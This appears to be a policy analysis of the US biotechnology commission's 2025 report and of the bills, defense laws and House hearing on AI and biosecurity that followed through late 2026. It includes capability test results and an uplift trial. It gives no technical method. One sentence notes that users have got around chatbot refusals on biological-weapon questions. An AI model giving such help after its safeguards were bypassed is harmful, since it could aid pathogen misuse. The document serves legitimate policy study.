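Recommendation 4.4a contains most of the commission's proposals against misuse. The commissioners thought the government relied on crude tools, such as moratoriums and lists of dangerous organisms. Moratoriums stop research when oversight can't keep up. Lists, like the one the Federal Select Agent Program uses, work well for familiar pathogens but poorly for new ones, including those that someone might design with AI.

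The government is also slow to update its policies, taking 13 years to revise its guidance on screening DNA orders and 10 years to modernize its oversight of research that could be misused or could produce more dangerous pathogens. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions. Many of them regard biosecurity as secondary to their main work.

The commission proposed a single body to replace much of this system. It would look for new risks, pay for research on safeguards, promote good practice and work with other countries. It would also take over the Select Agent Program, enforce DNA synthesis screening and license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Researchers could report problems without blame, and whistleblowers would have their own channel.

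The commission preferred to put the new body in the Commerce Department because the department has a record of promoting innovation and NIST already writes technical standards. The Select Agent Program and ASPR's guidance on synthesis screening would move to a department with much less experience of disease. Technical staff at NIST could help the new body keep its rules current, but a department that promotes an industry may be reluctant to regulate it. Congress would need to give the body enough independence to restrict a product that the rest of the department wanted to see succeed.

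Transferring the Select Agent Program to the Commerce Department would also disrupt the division of work among congressional committees. HELP and other committees would have a strong claim to jurisdiction over any bill that made the transfer.

AI is a small part of the plan. The new body could fund machine learning tools for predicting whether an unfamiliar genetic sequence is dangerous, and it would help the Department of Homeland Security with cybersecurity policies for biological algorithms and data. It would also test "equipment and advanced tools" in the laboratory, a phrase broad enough to include biological design tools. But developers would not have to submit their models, and the commission did not propose a standard that models must meet before release.

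The commission's report includes a diagram of the existing policies that the new approach would bring together. One of them is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, three months before the commission published the report. The commission did not recommend anything to replace the order's reporting rules for AI models.

### Competition and misuse

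Most of the AI material concerns competition. The four recommendations on producing and organizing data would cost $2.03 billion, about twice as much as recommendation 4.4a, and they take up 11 pages of the report, compared with four for the section on preventing harm. Including the national laboratory centers and the $5 billion research program makes the imbalance larger, although much of that money would go to work that doesn't involve AI.

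The commission did make safety a priority, however. Recommendation 4.4a, at $1.04 billion, is the fourth most expensive of the 49 recommendations and one of the 18 top priorities. The commission also proposed a combined $400 million for military exercises that involve biotechnology and for intelligence on how adversaries use it. Together these three items make up just under 10 percent of the budget, but nearly all of that would go to laboratories, synthetic DNA and foreign governments. The amount for preventing the misuse of AI models can't be separated out, but it would probably be small because few of the tasks address that problem.

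Hopkins and colleagues had objected to this ordering in April 2024. They accepted that the government should know how the United States compares with its rivals, but argued that it should design its rules for AI and biology mainly to protect the public. They replied before the final report came out, so they were criticizing the commission's general approach rather than its 49 recommendations. The commission partly met their request on DNA synthesis, since the new body would enforce screening, but it did not adopt their proposal for mandatory model testing.

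The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology gave three reasons for its approach. The first concerns its mandate, since biological threats exist without modern biotechnology and other groups, such as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, already study the full range of them. This justifies leaving out hospital preparedness and stockpiles of ordinary vaccines, but it does not explain the lack of model testing, because using AI to design a pathogen is clearly a matter of emerging biotechnology.

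The second reason is that technological leadership protects the country. The commissioners wrote that the best deterrent is to master biotechnology, so that the country can prevent, detect and respond to an attack. They cited the State Department's assessment that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programs. A government might abandon an attack if it expected the United States to identify the pathogen and produce a vaccine quickly. A small group that doesn't expect to survive is harder to deter, and deterrence doesn't apply to accidents. Better vaccines would still save lives in both cases, but only after people had begun to fall ill.

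The third reason is that badly designed rules drive innovation away. The commission pointed to the calls for a pause in AI development that followed the release of ChatGPT, and argued that researchers lose time, money and public trust when work stops suddenly. It wanted a government body with enough expertise to adjust the rules continuously. This criticism of moratoria is fair, but it is as much a reason for early testing as for regulatory restraint. A developer that learns of a biological danger before release can correct it, and so may avoid the kind of emergency halt that the commission wanted to prevent.

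The commission also issued a classified annex, which it said gives more detail on how to prioritize biotechnology for national security. The annex may discuss AI threats at greater length. But the public recommendations are the easiest for Congress to turn into law, and they leave an obvious gap. The commission wanted its new safety body in the Commerce Department, where NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was already testing AI models. Congress could fill the gap by requiring developers to submit models with serious biological capabilities to both bodies for joint testing, while keeping all of the commission's plans for data and laboratories.

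## What Congress did with the commission's recommendations

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) released its final report on 8 April 2025, and a House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on it the same day. Over the next 20 months, Congress enacted part of the commission's plan, but its provisions on AI and biological data applied mainly to the Defense Department. The equivalent bills for civilian research had not become law by the start of December 2026 and were due to expire about a month later.

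### A biotechnology office in the White House

Senator Todd Young, the commission's chairman, introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387) the day after the report came out. The House version is H.R. 2756. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), the bill would have the president run an initiative to promote national security, productivity and competitiveness through biotechnology. It would also create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President.

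The office would coordinate federal work on biotechnology research, regulation, workforce training and national security. The commission's data plans, which divided the work among the Energy Department, NIST and the Interior Department, show why it wanted such an office. If each agency chose its own data format, researchers would struggle to combine the results. An office close to the president could settle disagreements among the agencies, though they would still need money from Congress to do the work.

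In *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), the trade publication BioCentury found it unclear how the bill fitted with President Trump's efforts to shrink the government. The commission had finished its report in 2024, before he began cutting research funding and federal staff. Smaller agencies may need more coordination, but a White House office has little influence if the president doesn't want it.

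The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* lists a Senate HELP Committee hearing on 19 March 2026 as the last action on S. 1387. HELP also approved the 2023 study of AI and health security, but S. 1387 concerns economic and military competition more than health emergencies.

House appropriators took a smaller step in 2026. They recognized the importance of central coordination in the report accompanying a spending bill, and directed the White House budget office to report on federal biotechnology spending and overlapping regulations. Agencies usually follow a committee's report, but only the text of an enacted bill is law. NSCEB (2026) therefore overstated the force of such report language when it wrote in its July newsletter that it has "the weight of law".

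### The defense law for fiscal year 2026

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Gruenspecht, Beck and Cox, *New Biotech Nat'l Security Controls May Have Blunted Impact*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin (2025) traced the act's biotechnology provisions for the Defense Department to the commission's report.

The provision closest to the commission's AI proposals is section 245, "Biological Data for Artificial Intelligence". It covers how the Defense Department collects and stores biological data produced with its funding, so that researchers can analyze the data with AI. The commission had recommended a similar rule for federally funded research in general, but Congress enacted it only for the Defense Department. The new requirements could apply to a university laboratory that tests enzymes with the department's money, but would not apply to one doing the same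 experiments with a grant from the National Institutes of Health.

Section 245 could also help people misuse biology, because making data easier for AI to use helps everyone who has access to them. Its effect on safety depends on which datasets the department opens and to whom.

Several other provisions create duties rather than studies:

- The department must set up a Biotechnology Management Office. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the office will oversee research, development and acquisition.
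- The department must make sure that its requirements for military products leave room for products made with biology, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.
- Section 851 prohibits contracts with certain biotechnology providers. It is a new version of the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese companies that the commission supported and that failed in the previous Congress.

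Section 246 mostly requires planning. The department must write a biotechnology strategy and report to Congress on what emerging biotechnologies mean for national security. The report must also weigh the benefits of a "grand challenge" research competition, according to *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary from the Association of American Universities. The commission had asked for at least $5 billion for such research, but section 246 requires only this assessment.

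The NDAA also carried the annual law for the intelligence agencies, which AIP said included provisions on AI and biotechnology. The Senate Intelligence Committee's version addressed the commission's worry about American biological data reaching China. According to NSCEB, it would require the Director of National Intelligence to help the FBI and the government's foreign investment reviewers examine Chinese attempts to acquire such data. The director would also have to write a strategy for filling gaps in intelligence about Chinese investment in American biotechnology companies.

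None of these duties concerns whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. Shortly before the law passed, BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted that it would do little to restrict Chinese companies or bring defense-funded research to market.

### AI-ready data for civilian research

Young and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069) on 12 March 2026. The bill would extend to civilian agencies the work that section 245 began at the Defense Department. NIST would define AI-ready biological data and write standards for it. The bill would also set minimum requirements for "qualified" federally funded research, according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), so some projects would not have to meet them.

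The Senate bill would direct NIST "to establish" the definitions and standards. The U.S. House's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), H.R. 7907, would direct it "to facilitate the establishment of" them, which could leave more of the writing to scientists and companies. Laboratories might find the resulting standards easier to follow, but writing them could take longer if the participants disagree.

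The Senate sent its bill to the Commerce Committee, and the House sent its version to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, both of which handle technology. Neither version is before the committees that handle health legislation, Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) and House Energy and Commerce, although much of the country's biological data comes from health research. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described S. 4069 as a proposal that the next Congress might consider.

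Other bills would carry out more of the commission's data plan. The Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770), introduced on 11 June 2026, would create the single point of access to federal collections. America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832 and S. 4023) would give the Interior Department 180 days to begin sequencing organisms on public land. The Cloud LAB Act (H.R. 7801 and S. 2676) would establish a national network of automated laboratories, according to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*.

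These bills have support from both parties. Young's cosponsors on the Living Library bill include the conservative Republican Tom Cotton and the liberal Democrat Ron Wyden. The commission's list of endorsers includes the drug company Eli Lilly, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and the American Society for Microbiology. The bill avoids human genetic data and offers something to both conservation groups and companies that want training data. Despite this support, committees with crowded agendas may not take up the bills.

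### A threat assessment and a set of letters

S. 4363 would have the government's next biodefense threat assessment examine the risks of engineering biology, meaning the use of engineering methods to give living cells new functions. The assessment would also consider how to modernize the laws, regulations and programs on biosafety, biosecurity and biodefense.

The bill would produce only advice, which is much weaker than the licensing body the commission wanted. It could still be useful, because officials would have to consider new kinds of biological threat alongside the laws meant to control them. Its value for AI would depend on whether officials examined the models that design biological sequences as well as the laboratories that make those sequences.

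On 9 September 2026, the House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, and Rich McCormick of Georgia, who chairs its investigations subcommittee, wrote to the heads of the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation as part of the committee's oversight. They asked whether the agencies had implemented the commission's recommendations, where there were gaps in security, and what new powers or money the agencies needed, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). They said the convergence of biotechnology and AI creates both opportunities and security risks.

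The choice of agencies fits the commission's plan reasonably well, except that NIST received no letter, although it had a large role in the plan and the Science Committee oversees it.

The question was fair, because an agency can start some of this work under its existing powers. But the commission wrote its 49 recommendations for Congress, and an agency could reasonably reply that it was waiting for Congress to fund them. The letters may be most useful for preparing later bills, since the agencies could identify the legal powers they lack. Babin and McCormick, both Republicans, will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so their successors will decide what to do with the answers.

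### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

The two Armed Services committees approved their versions of the next NDAA in June 2026. Both contain more biotechnology provisions, and the Senate version includes one on the biological dangers of AI.

Section 1654 of the Senate bill would require the defense secretary to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models. The department could not buy a model inconsistent with the framework, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). This would be a binding rule, and it goes further on AI models than the commission's report did.

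The rule would work through the department's purchasing. If a company wanted to sell the military a model for planning laboratory experiments, officials would evaluate the model under the framework. If it gave dangerous help with pathogens, the company would have to fix the problem or lose the sale, but it could still sell the same model to everyone else. Section 1654 would protect the public only indirectly, by giving companies that want defense contracts a reason to add safeguards to all their products.

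Officials would learn a good deal about a product before buying it if the department wrote the framework to require tests of uplift, with and without the model's usual safeguards, but very little if it required only a written assurance from the developer.

Another Senate provision, section 882, would stop certain organizations that work with the department from giving sensitive information about synthetic biology to "foreign entities of concern". This could protect some data that the commission's privacy-based definition of sensitive data left out.

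The House committee's version focuses more on laboratories and manufacturing. Two of its requirements matter most for AI and biosecurity, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026). The department would have to run a pilot program to support cloud laboratories, at least one of them for biotechnology. It would also have to test wastewater monitoring at some military sites, along with a "pathogen-agnostic" system. Such a system looks for signs of any pathogen rather than only those on a fixed list, so it might detect a new organism designed with AI.

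Other House provisions are weaker than they appear. The bill authorizes the department to run a pilot program for making biological products near deployed troops but does not require it to. The House committee put its request for a briefing on foreign biotechnology threats in its report, not in the bill, and the Senate committee did the same with its request for a comparison of American and Chinese biotechnology.

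The bill's future is uncertain. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate never voted on its version because Democrats objected to the level of defense spending and to the conflict with Iran. Even so, staff began reconciling the two versions in September.

In mid-November, Holland & Knight still thought Congress would probably enact the bill, though not before December, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. The leaders of the two committees were still negotiating after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. In an early December headline, Defense Daily called support for the bill "tenuous".

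Section 1654 is especially at risk because the full Senate has not voted on it and the commission's list of biotechnology provisions in the House committee's bill contains no equivalent. Negotiators could drop it without a public vote. The whole bill will expire if Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027.

### Protecting biological data as infrastructure

Young and Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, announced two more bills with three House members on 24 September 2026. The House sponsors were Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, both commissioners, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat.

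The Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) addresses a gap in how the government organizes protection against cyberattacks and other threats. Officials divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as health care and agriculture. Biotechnology companies fall into several of them, so they may not know which officials to turn to. Starks reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (2026) that Boston Scientific and Amgen had disclosed cyberattacks in the previous two months.

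The bill would keep the existing sixteen sectors and give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to produce and carry out a work plan. The department would identify the companies and groups involved, tell them what protection they already have and bring them into the councils that represent each sector. It would then update its strategic plans by 30 September 2027 and evaluate the results within two years of the update. The government might therefore not confirm until 2029 that a company still fell between sectors.

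The Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) matters more for AI because it covers the data developers use to train models. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to treat certain genetic data systems as critical infrastructure. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would oversee the systems' security and train federal staff to protect them.

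The bill covers systems with "genomic sequences and other sensitive biometric data", according to National Law Review (2026). The word "other" suggests the drafters mainly had human genomes in mind, so the bill might not cover data on dangerous viruses. The commission's definition of sensitive data has the same gap. Congress could make the coverage clear by naming hazardous pathogen data in the bill.

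### Whether the content or the defense bill mattered more

By 1 August 2026, the commission counted 26 provisions signed into law, which reflected 25 of its 49 recommendations "either in full or in part" (NSCEB, 2026). Because the total includes partial adoption, a requirement for one department can count toward a recommendation that the commission meant for the whole government.

The timing suggests that the defense law (NDAA) was the main route for enacting the commission's recommendations. NSCEB had counted 21 enacted provisions by 1 January, two weeks after Trump signed the NDAA, although other laws may account for some of them. The table lists the main AI-related measures and the infrastructure bills. The committees for the infrastructure bills are inferred from the homeland security law they would amend.

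| Recommendation | Bill | Committee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1a, coordination office | S. 1387 | Senate HELP | Hearing in March 2026 |
| 4.1b, AI-ready data for federally funded research | S. 4069 and H.R. 7907 | Senate Commerce; House Science | Introduced in March 2026 |
| 4.1b, for the Defense Department only | Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 245 | Armed Services | Law since December 2025 |
| 4.1d, cloud laboratories, for the Defense Department only | House's fiscal 2027 NDAA | House Armed Services | Approved in committee in June 2026; NDAA under negotiation |
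| No direct match: biosecurity framework for AI models | Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA, section 1654 | Senate Armed Services | Approved in committee in June 2026; NDAA under negotiation |
| 2.4a, critical infrastructure | H.R. 10569/S. 5502 and H.R. 10568/S. 5522 | Probably the homeland security committees | Introduced in September 2026 |

The military and civilian versions of the AI-ready data proposal share a purpose, but the military version became law within nine months of the commission's report, while the civilian version was still a proposal in November 2026. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, a guide for government contractors, lists section 245, the military version, among the measures that were absent from the draft House and Senate bills. Negotiators therefore probably added it while combining the two bills, which let it avoid the usual scrutiny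 in a way that a standalone bill cannot.

Khanna, a member of the commission, was also the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services subcommittee that approved four of the biotechnology provisions as amendments in July 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025). The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 had already included proposals that the commission made in May 2024, before its final report, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024).

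Access explains only part of the outcome. Khanna had no vote on the Senate committee, which wrote its own biotechnology provisions. The proposals also had a military rationale, regardless of who sponsored them. *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, described uses for biotechnology in deterrence, logistics and protecting troops.

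Commissioners also tried to add civilian proposals to the House's 2027 defense bill. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 amendments that members submitted, six of them from Bice or Khanna. They included the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, the Living Library bill and both infrastructure measures. The House passed its defense bill in July, and in September the sponsors introduced the infrastructure measures as separate bills, which suggests that the amendments had not succeeded despite their well-placed sponsors.

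The successful proposals all gave instructions to the Defense Department, so the Armed Services committees could approve them without asking another committee to give up jurisdiction. Khanna recognized this limit in July 2025, when he said that much work remained in matters under "the jurisdiction of other committees". Whether a recommendation succeeded therefore depended mainly on which agency it involved. Congress took up the parts that the military could carry out and left the rest to committees with less need to pass a bill every year.

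One civilian bill shows that other committees will act on an uncontroversial idea. In March 2026, a House committee voted 46 to 0 to approve the Biodefense Diplomacy Enhancement Act (H.R. 7653), according to LegiList's *Biological and life sciences*. The bill would have the State Department work more closely with allies on biotechnology and biosecurity. Its supporters also submitted it as an amendment to the defense bill, presumably because even a unanimous committee vote does not guarantee floor time.

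This route limits what Congress can do for biosecurity. The Defense Department can require good data from its own researchers and refuse to buy a dangerous model, but it cannot license a civilian laboratory or test a chatbot that it does not plan to buy. The commission's proposed biosafety and biosecurity body would need those wider powers, and a defense committee could not easily create it alone.

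### The end of the commission

The commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026, according to its September newsletter. The October newsletter's count of 85 days left matches that date. The commission's 2025 report gave a date about 12 weeks earlier, which suggests that Congress extended the mandate.

The commission's executive director, Caitlin Frazer, has asked supporters to plan how they will continue its work in 2027. The commission will close three days before the 119th Congress ends, so lawmakers who want to reintroduce its unfinished bills will have to do so without its staff's help.

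## The December 2025 House hearing on AI and biology

On 17 December 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held a hearing titled "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". The subcommittee considered whether AI could help someone make a pathogen, a question not covered in the defense law for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed the next day. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, chaired the hearing, and Yvette Clarke of New York was the senior Democrat.

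This was an oversight hearing, so the members were gathering information rather than preparing a bill for a vote. The subcommittee had already examined laboratory safety in April 2023, in a hearing on whether science was outpacing safety policy, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The biosafety of risky research* (2025).

### The witnesses

Jassi Pannu is a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security who once developed diagnostic tools at Google AI. She also co-wrote the April 2024 reply to the biotechnology commission. Matthew McKnight runs the biosecurity business of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company.

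The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists them alongside James Diggans, who leads policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and Fiona Havers, who used to lead a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that tracked hospitalizations for respiratory viruses. The database does not match witnesses to hearings, but the four names appear together, so Diggans and Havers were very probably the other two witnesses.

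Pannu gave Congress a detailed list of requests. In published answers, McKnight promotes AI as a defense but does not ask for a particular law. The committee's excerpts do not quote Diggans or Havers, but Diggans supported mandatory checks on DNA orders by signing the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. He had also joined a Capitol Hill discussion where speakers described voluntary screening as a weakness, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. Havers's experience was closest to the Democrats' main concern, the state of the public health system.

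None of the four witnesses represented an AI company or CAISI, the government's AI testing center. The 2023 Senate Judiciary hearing, by contrast, had no biosecurity specialist among its witnesses.

### Pannu's five recommendations

Pannu (2025), in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, asked Congress to:

- give CAISI authority to define which biological AI models pose risks to society;
- fund CAISI to track the benefits and risks of chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots;
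- have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy write a framework for controlling biological data;
- make sure that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) covers AI-designed agents and toxins as it revises its biosafety rules;
- pass a law on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a digital sequence.

The first recommendation concerns biological design tools, which Pannu thought were neglected. CAISI was already working with AI companies to test whether chatbots could help create biological threats, but design tools had not received the same testing. Their developers often released new versions without basic safety assessments. Specialists also had not agreed on which abilities were dangerous or how to test for them.

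CAISI would therefore write a list of "capabilities of concern", similar to the categories the government uses to identify research that people could misuse. It would review the list at least every six months. Models with a listed capability would get closer scrutiny, and developers could share lower-risk models openly.

Defining models by capability makes sense because their intended use is a poor guide to what they can do. A model that designs a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy might also design one that escapes the immunity people get from vaccines. The approach would also avoid the main flaw in the Romney and Hawley bills, whose computing thresholds would miss small design tools. Like Cantwell's framework, though, it may require officials to test a model to learn whether the rules cover it. Pannu wanted CAISI to develop evaluations to be used before a model is developed and again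 before it is released. An early review could help because a developer's plans and training data give some indication of what a model will learn.

The results would then determine which safeguards applied. For example, the standards might require the developer of a general tool for designing working viruses to keep the tool's code and weights private.

Pannu left enforcement mostly open. Authority to define a dangerous model does not by itself let CAISI demand a copy or stop a release, and she pointed out that no federal law required companies to report test results to the center. In 2024 she and her coauthors had called for mandatory testing of highly capable models before release, but she did not repeat that demand in her five recommendations. Lawmakers writing a bill based on them would still have to decide whether developers must take part.

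Second, she recommended that CAISI track the systems that connect these tools. An AI agent can plan a series of tasks and run other software, which could let people use specialized design tools they don't understand. Robotic laboratories could then do some of the physical work.

### Controls on pathogen data

Pannu wanted to restrict a narrow category of new data on dangerous pathogens. Her main example was a comprehensive record of how genetic changes in a pandemic virus alter its behavior. A developer could train a model on such data to predict which changes would make the virus spread more easily. Nobody could take the data back after an anonymous download.

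She and her colleagues had drafted five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Each higher level covers data that pose more risk relative to their benefits, and adds more controls. The framework draws on earlier lists of worrying experimental results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Approved researchers would use the most sensitive data inside secure computing systems that met federal standards.

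This would fill a gap in the biotechnology commission's data plan, which did not sort data by how useful they are for making pathogens more dangerous. Pannu compared her proposal to the limits scientists already accept on medical records. The comparison is fair with regard to access, but privacy rules protect the people described in the data, whereas pathogen controls have to prevent misuse by people who may have a legitimate reason for access. Pathogen controls also do little about data that are already public, so they would be most useful for large new datasets, particularly those the government is paying researchers to produce.

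Some developers had already removed viral data from their training sets voluntarily. Pannu objected that no government-backed panel had told them which data mattered, so they had to decide for themselves.

### Biosafety rules for AI designs

The NIH Guidelines assume that a researcher chooses each genetic change. A biosafety reviewer can then consider the planned changes and decide what precautions the experiment needs. A researcher using generative AI may instead ask for a protein or virus with certain properties and receive a design whose changes nobody chose individually.

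Pannu asked Congress to make the NIH specify when a human expert must review such a design and how that expert should set the precautions. She also wanted to merge the NIH's rules with the CDC's laboratory safety manual and make compliance a condition of federal funding. Pathogens that could cause pandemics would face stricter rules than some do now, because existing risk groups are based too much on the danger to laboratory staff and too little on the danger to everyone else.

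Her fifth recommendation was to put one agency, such as the Commerce Department or the health department, in charge of mandatory DNA synthesis screening.

### Republican questions

Joyce began with the benefits of AI for patients, then said the government must keep checking whether its safeguards and reporting systems are adequate. The three exchanges in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) all feature Republican members. The majority's staff chose the exchanges, so they reflect what Republicans wanted to publicize more than the discussion as a whole.

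Dan Crenshaw of Texas, who had cosponsored the House risk assessment bill in 2023, asked how AI could help find biological threats. McKnight answered that the tools that design new proteins can also work in reverse. They could help determine what a genetic sequence from a sample does. This would be valuable for an engineered organism that is not on any government list.

Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early warning signs of AI-enabled misuse, including those in digital activity and supply chains. McKnight described Ginkgo's Biothreat Radar, which sequences DNA from places such as airports and uses AI to identify the pathogens present. Another tool, developed with the intelligence agencies' research arm, estimates whether an organism is genetically engineered.

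These systems could give health officials extra time, but McKnight was also describing his own company's business. The systems work on physical samples, so they would usually detect a pathogen only after someone had made or released it. Evidence that a pathogen was engineered would not show that AI had been involved. The published part of his answer does not address the digital and supply chain signs, which might reveal an attack earlier.

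Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which parts of President Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research could stop these threats. Pannu pointed to its call for a law on DNA synthesis screening. She also suggested that Congress ask about the White House's overdue policies on dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

### Democratic objections

The Democratic leaders used their opening statements to criticize the administration's health policies. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025) accused Trump and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. of destroying the country's tools for pandemic preparedness, and Kennedy of gutting the health department's workforce and lying about vaccine safety. She argued that the country was less prepared for any pandemic, whether the virus was natural or made with AI.

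Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, said he had "very real concerns" about AI and biological weapons. But in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025), he also asked why Republicans would hold an oversight hearing on "hypothetical future threats" and not on measles, which was spreading in at least 13 states.

The Democrats were right that much of the response would be the same whatever the source of an outbreak. An AI tool that identifies a new virus is of limited use if the health department lacks the staff to act on the warning or people refuse the vaccine. That is a good reason to hold more hearings on preparedness, but not to skip this one. Health departments respond after people fall ill, while controls on models, data and synthetic DNA could prevent some attacks. A virus designed to escape existing vaccines would also strain even a well-run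 health system.

Both Democrats objected to an executive order that Trump had issued days earlier against state AI rules. Pallone argued that the order would increase risks, including to biosecurity. Neither statement identified a state law that reduced biological risk, so the argument was not well supported.

### What the virology test can show

Some of the strongest evidence in Pannu's testimony came from the Virology Capabilities Test, on which some chatbots outscored expert virologists. The test covers basic facts, images and tacit knowledge, practical know-how that scientists often learn from one another. On another test, ABC-Bench, the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and managing robotic equipment. The models' code also worked in a real laboratory.

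Pannu also reported that models had not yet beaten experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and that AI agents were still far from being independent computational biologists. These results are from 2025, and later models may do better.

A high virology score is a reason to investigate a chatbot, but it does not measure uplift, because the test compares the chatbot with an expert rather than comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't. A beginner with a chatbot might still ask the wrong question, fail to notice a bad answer or contaminate the cells. Commercial chatbots also refuse many questions about biological weapons, although some users have got around those safeguards.

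The evidence on design tools included a laboratory result. Researchers had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and had made working versions. This was an important demonstration, but a bacteriophage is very different from a human pandemic virus, and Pannu acknowledged that current design tools had significant limitations.

*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026) summarizes a June 2025 meeting, held six months before the hearing, where academic, industry and government experts identified bottlenecks in how researchers recognize and understand threats, particularly deliberate misuse.

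### The February 2026 trial

A randomized trial published two months after the hearing measured uplift more directly. Some of its 153 novice participants could use mid-2025 chatbots, while the rest had ordinary internet resources. In the chatbot group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

Those percentages amount to about four successes in the chatbot group and five in the other. The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but with so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore can't rule out that chatbots more than doubled a novice's chance of success, or that they greatly reduced it.

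The result is still evidence against a very large effect. If chatbots had enabled a third of novices to finish, about 25 people in the chatbot group would have finished. The result also supports the view that laboratory skill was a serious obstacle in 2025, however well chatbots scored on written tests.

It is much weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because companies have replaced the mid-2025 models with more capable ones. It also does not show how much a chatbot would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and might need help with only one step. Automation could weaken the obstacle further. Pannu noted that Ginkgo had announced a $47 million federal contract to build an autonomous microbiology laboratory.

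AI companies' own assessments can be more current because developers can test each new model before release. Pannu described these tests as measures of uplift, but the companies run them and choose whether to give CAISI the results. According to Legis1, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that frontier developers publish their findings on catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. That would make the assessments easier to check, though an independent trial would still be better evidence of what people can do in a laboratory.

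Congress could fund a larger trial with current models. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in the first trial. Including some trained biologists would help show who benefits most.

### After the hearing

The subcommittee does not appear to have followed the hearing with a bill, letter or report. Several later measures resemble Pannu's requests, but each has another likely origin.

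Young's voluntary testing bill of February 2026, S. 3952, covers models trained on biological sequences, but it grew out of a 2024 proposal. The Web of Biological Data Act followed in June, but Pannu had told the subcommittee in December that Congress was already considering the idea. The White House's July policy on high-risk research covers some laboratory work on AI-designed agents. Pannu had wanted the NIH's rules to cover such work, but the May 2025 order had already called for a new policy on dangerous research.

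The September 2026 letters described in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* came from a different committee than the one that held the December 2025 hearing.

The pandemic preparedness renewal was an obvious opportunity for Energy and Commerce to act, but the bill's sponsors did not mention AI when they announced it in November 2026. That month, the Congressional Research Service still listed new legislation on AI and biosecurity as something Congress might consider, along with closer oversight of voluntary standards and existing rules.

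## The bills to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory

Senator Markey and Representative Eshoo proposed mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA in July 2023, more than two years before Jassi Pannu asked a House subcommittee for a law on DNA synthesis in December 2025. At least three more bills followed theirs in the 119th Congress. The House passed one of these in July 2026, but it would help suppliers screen their orders without requiring them to. None of the four bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

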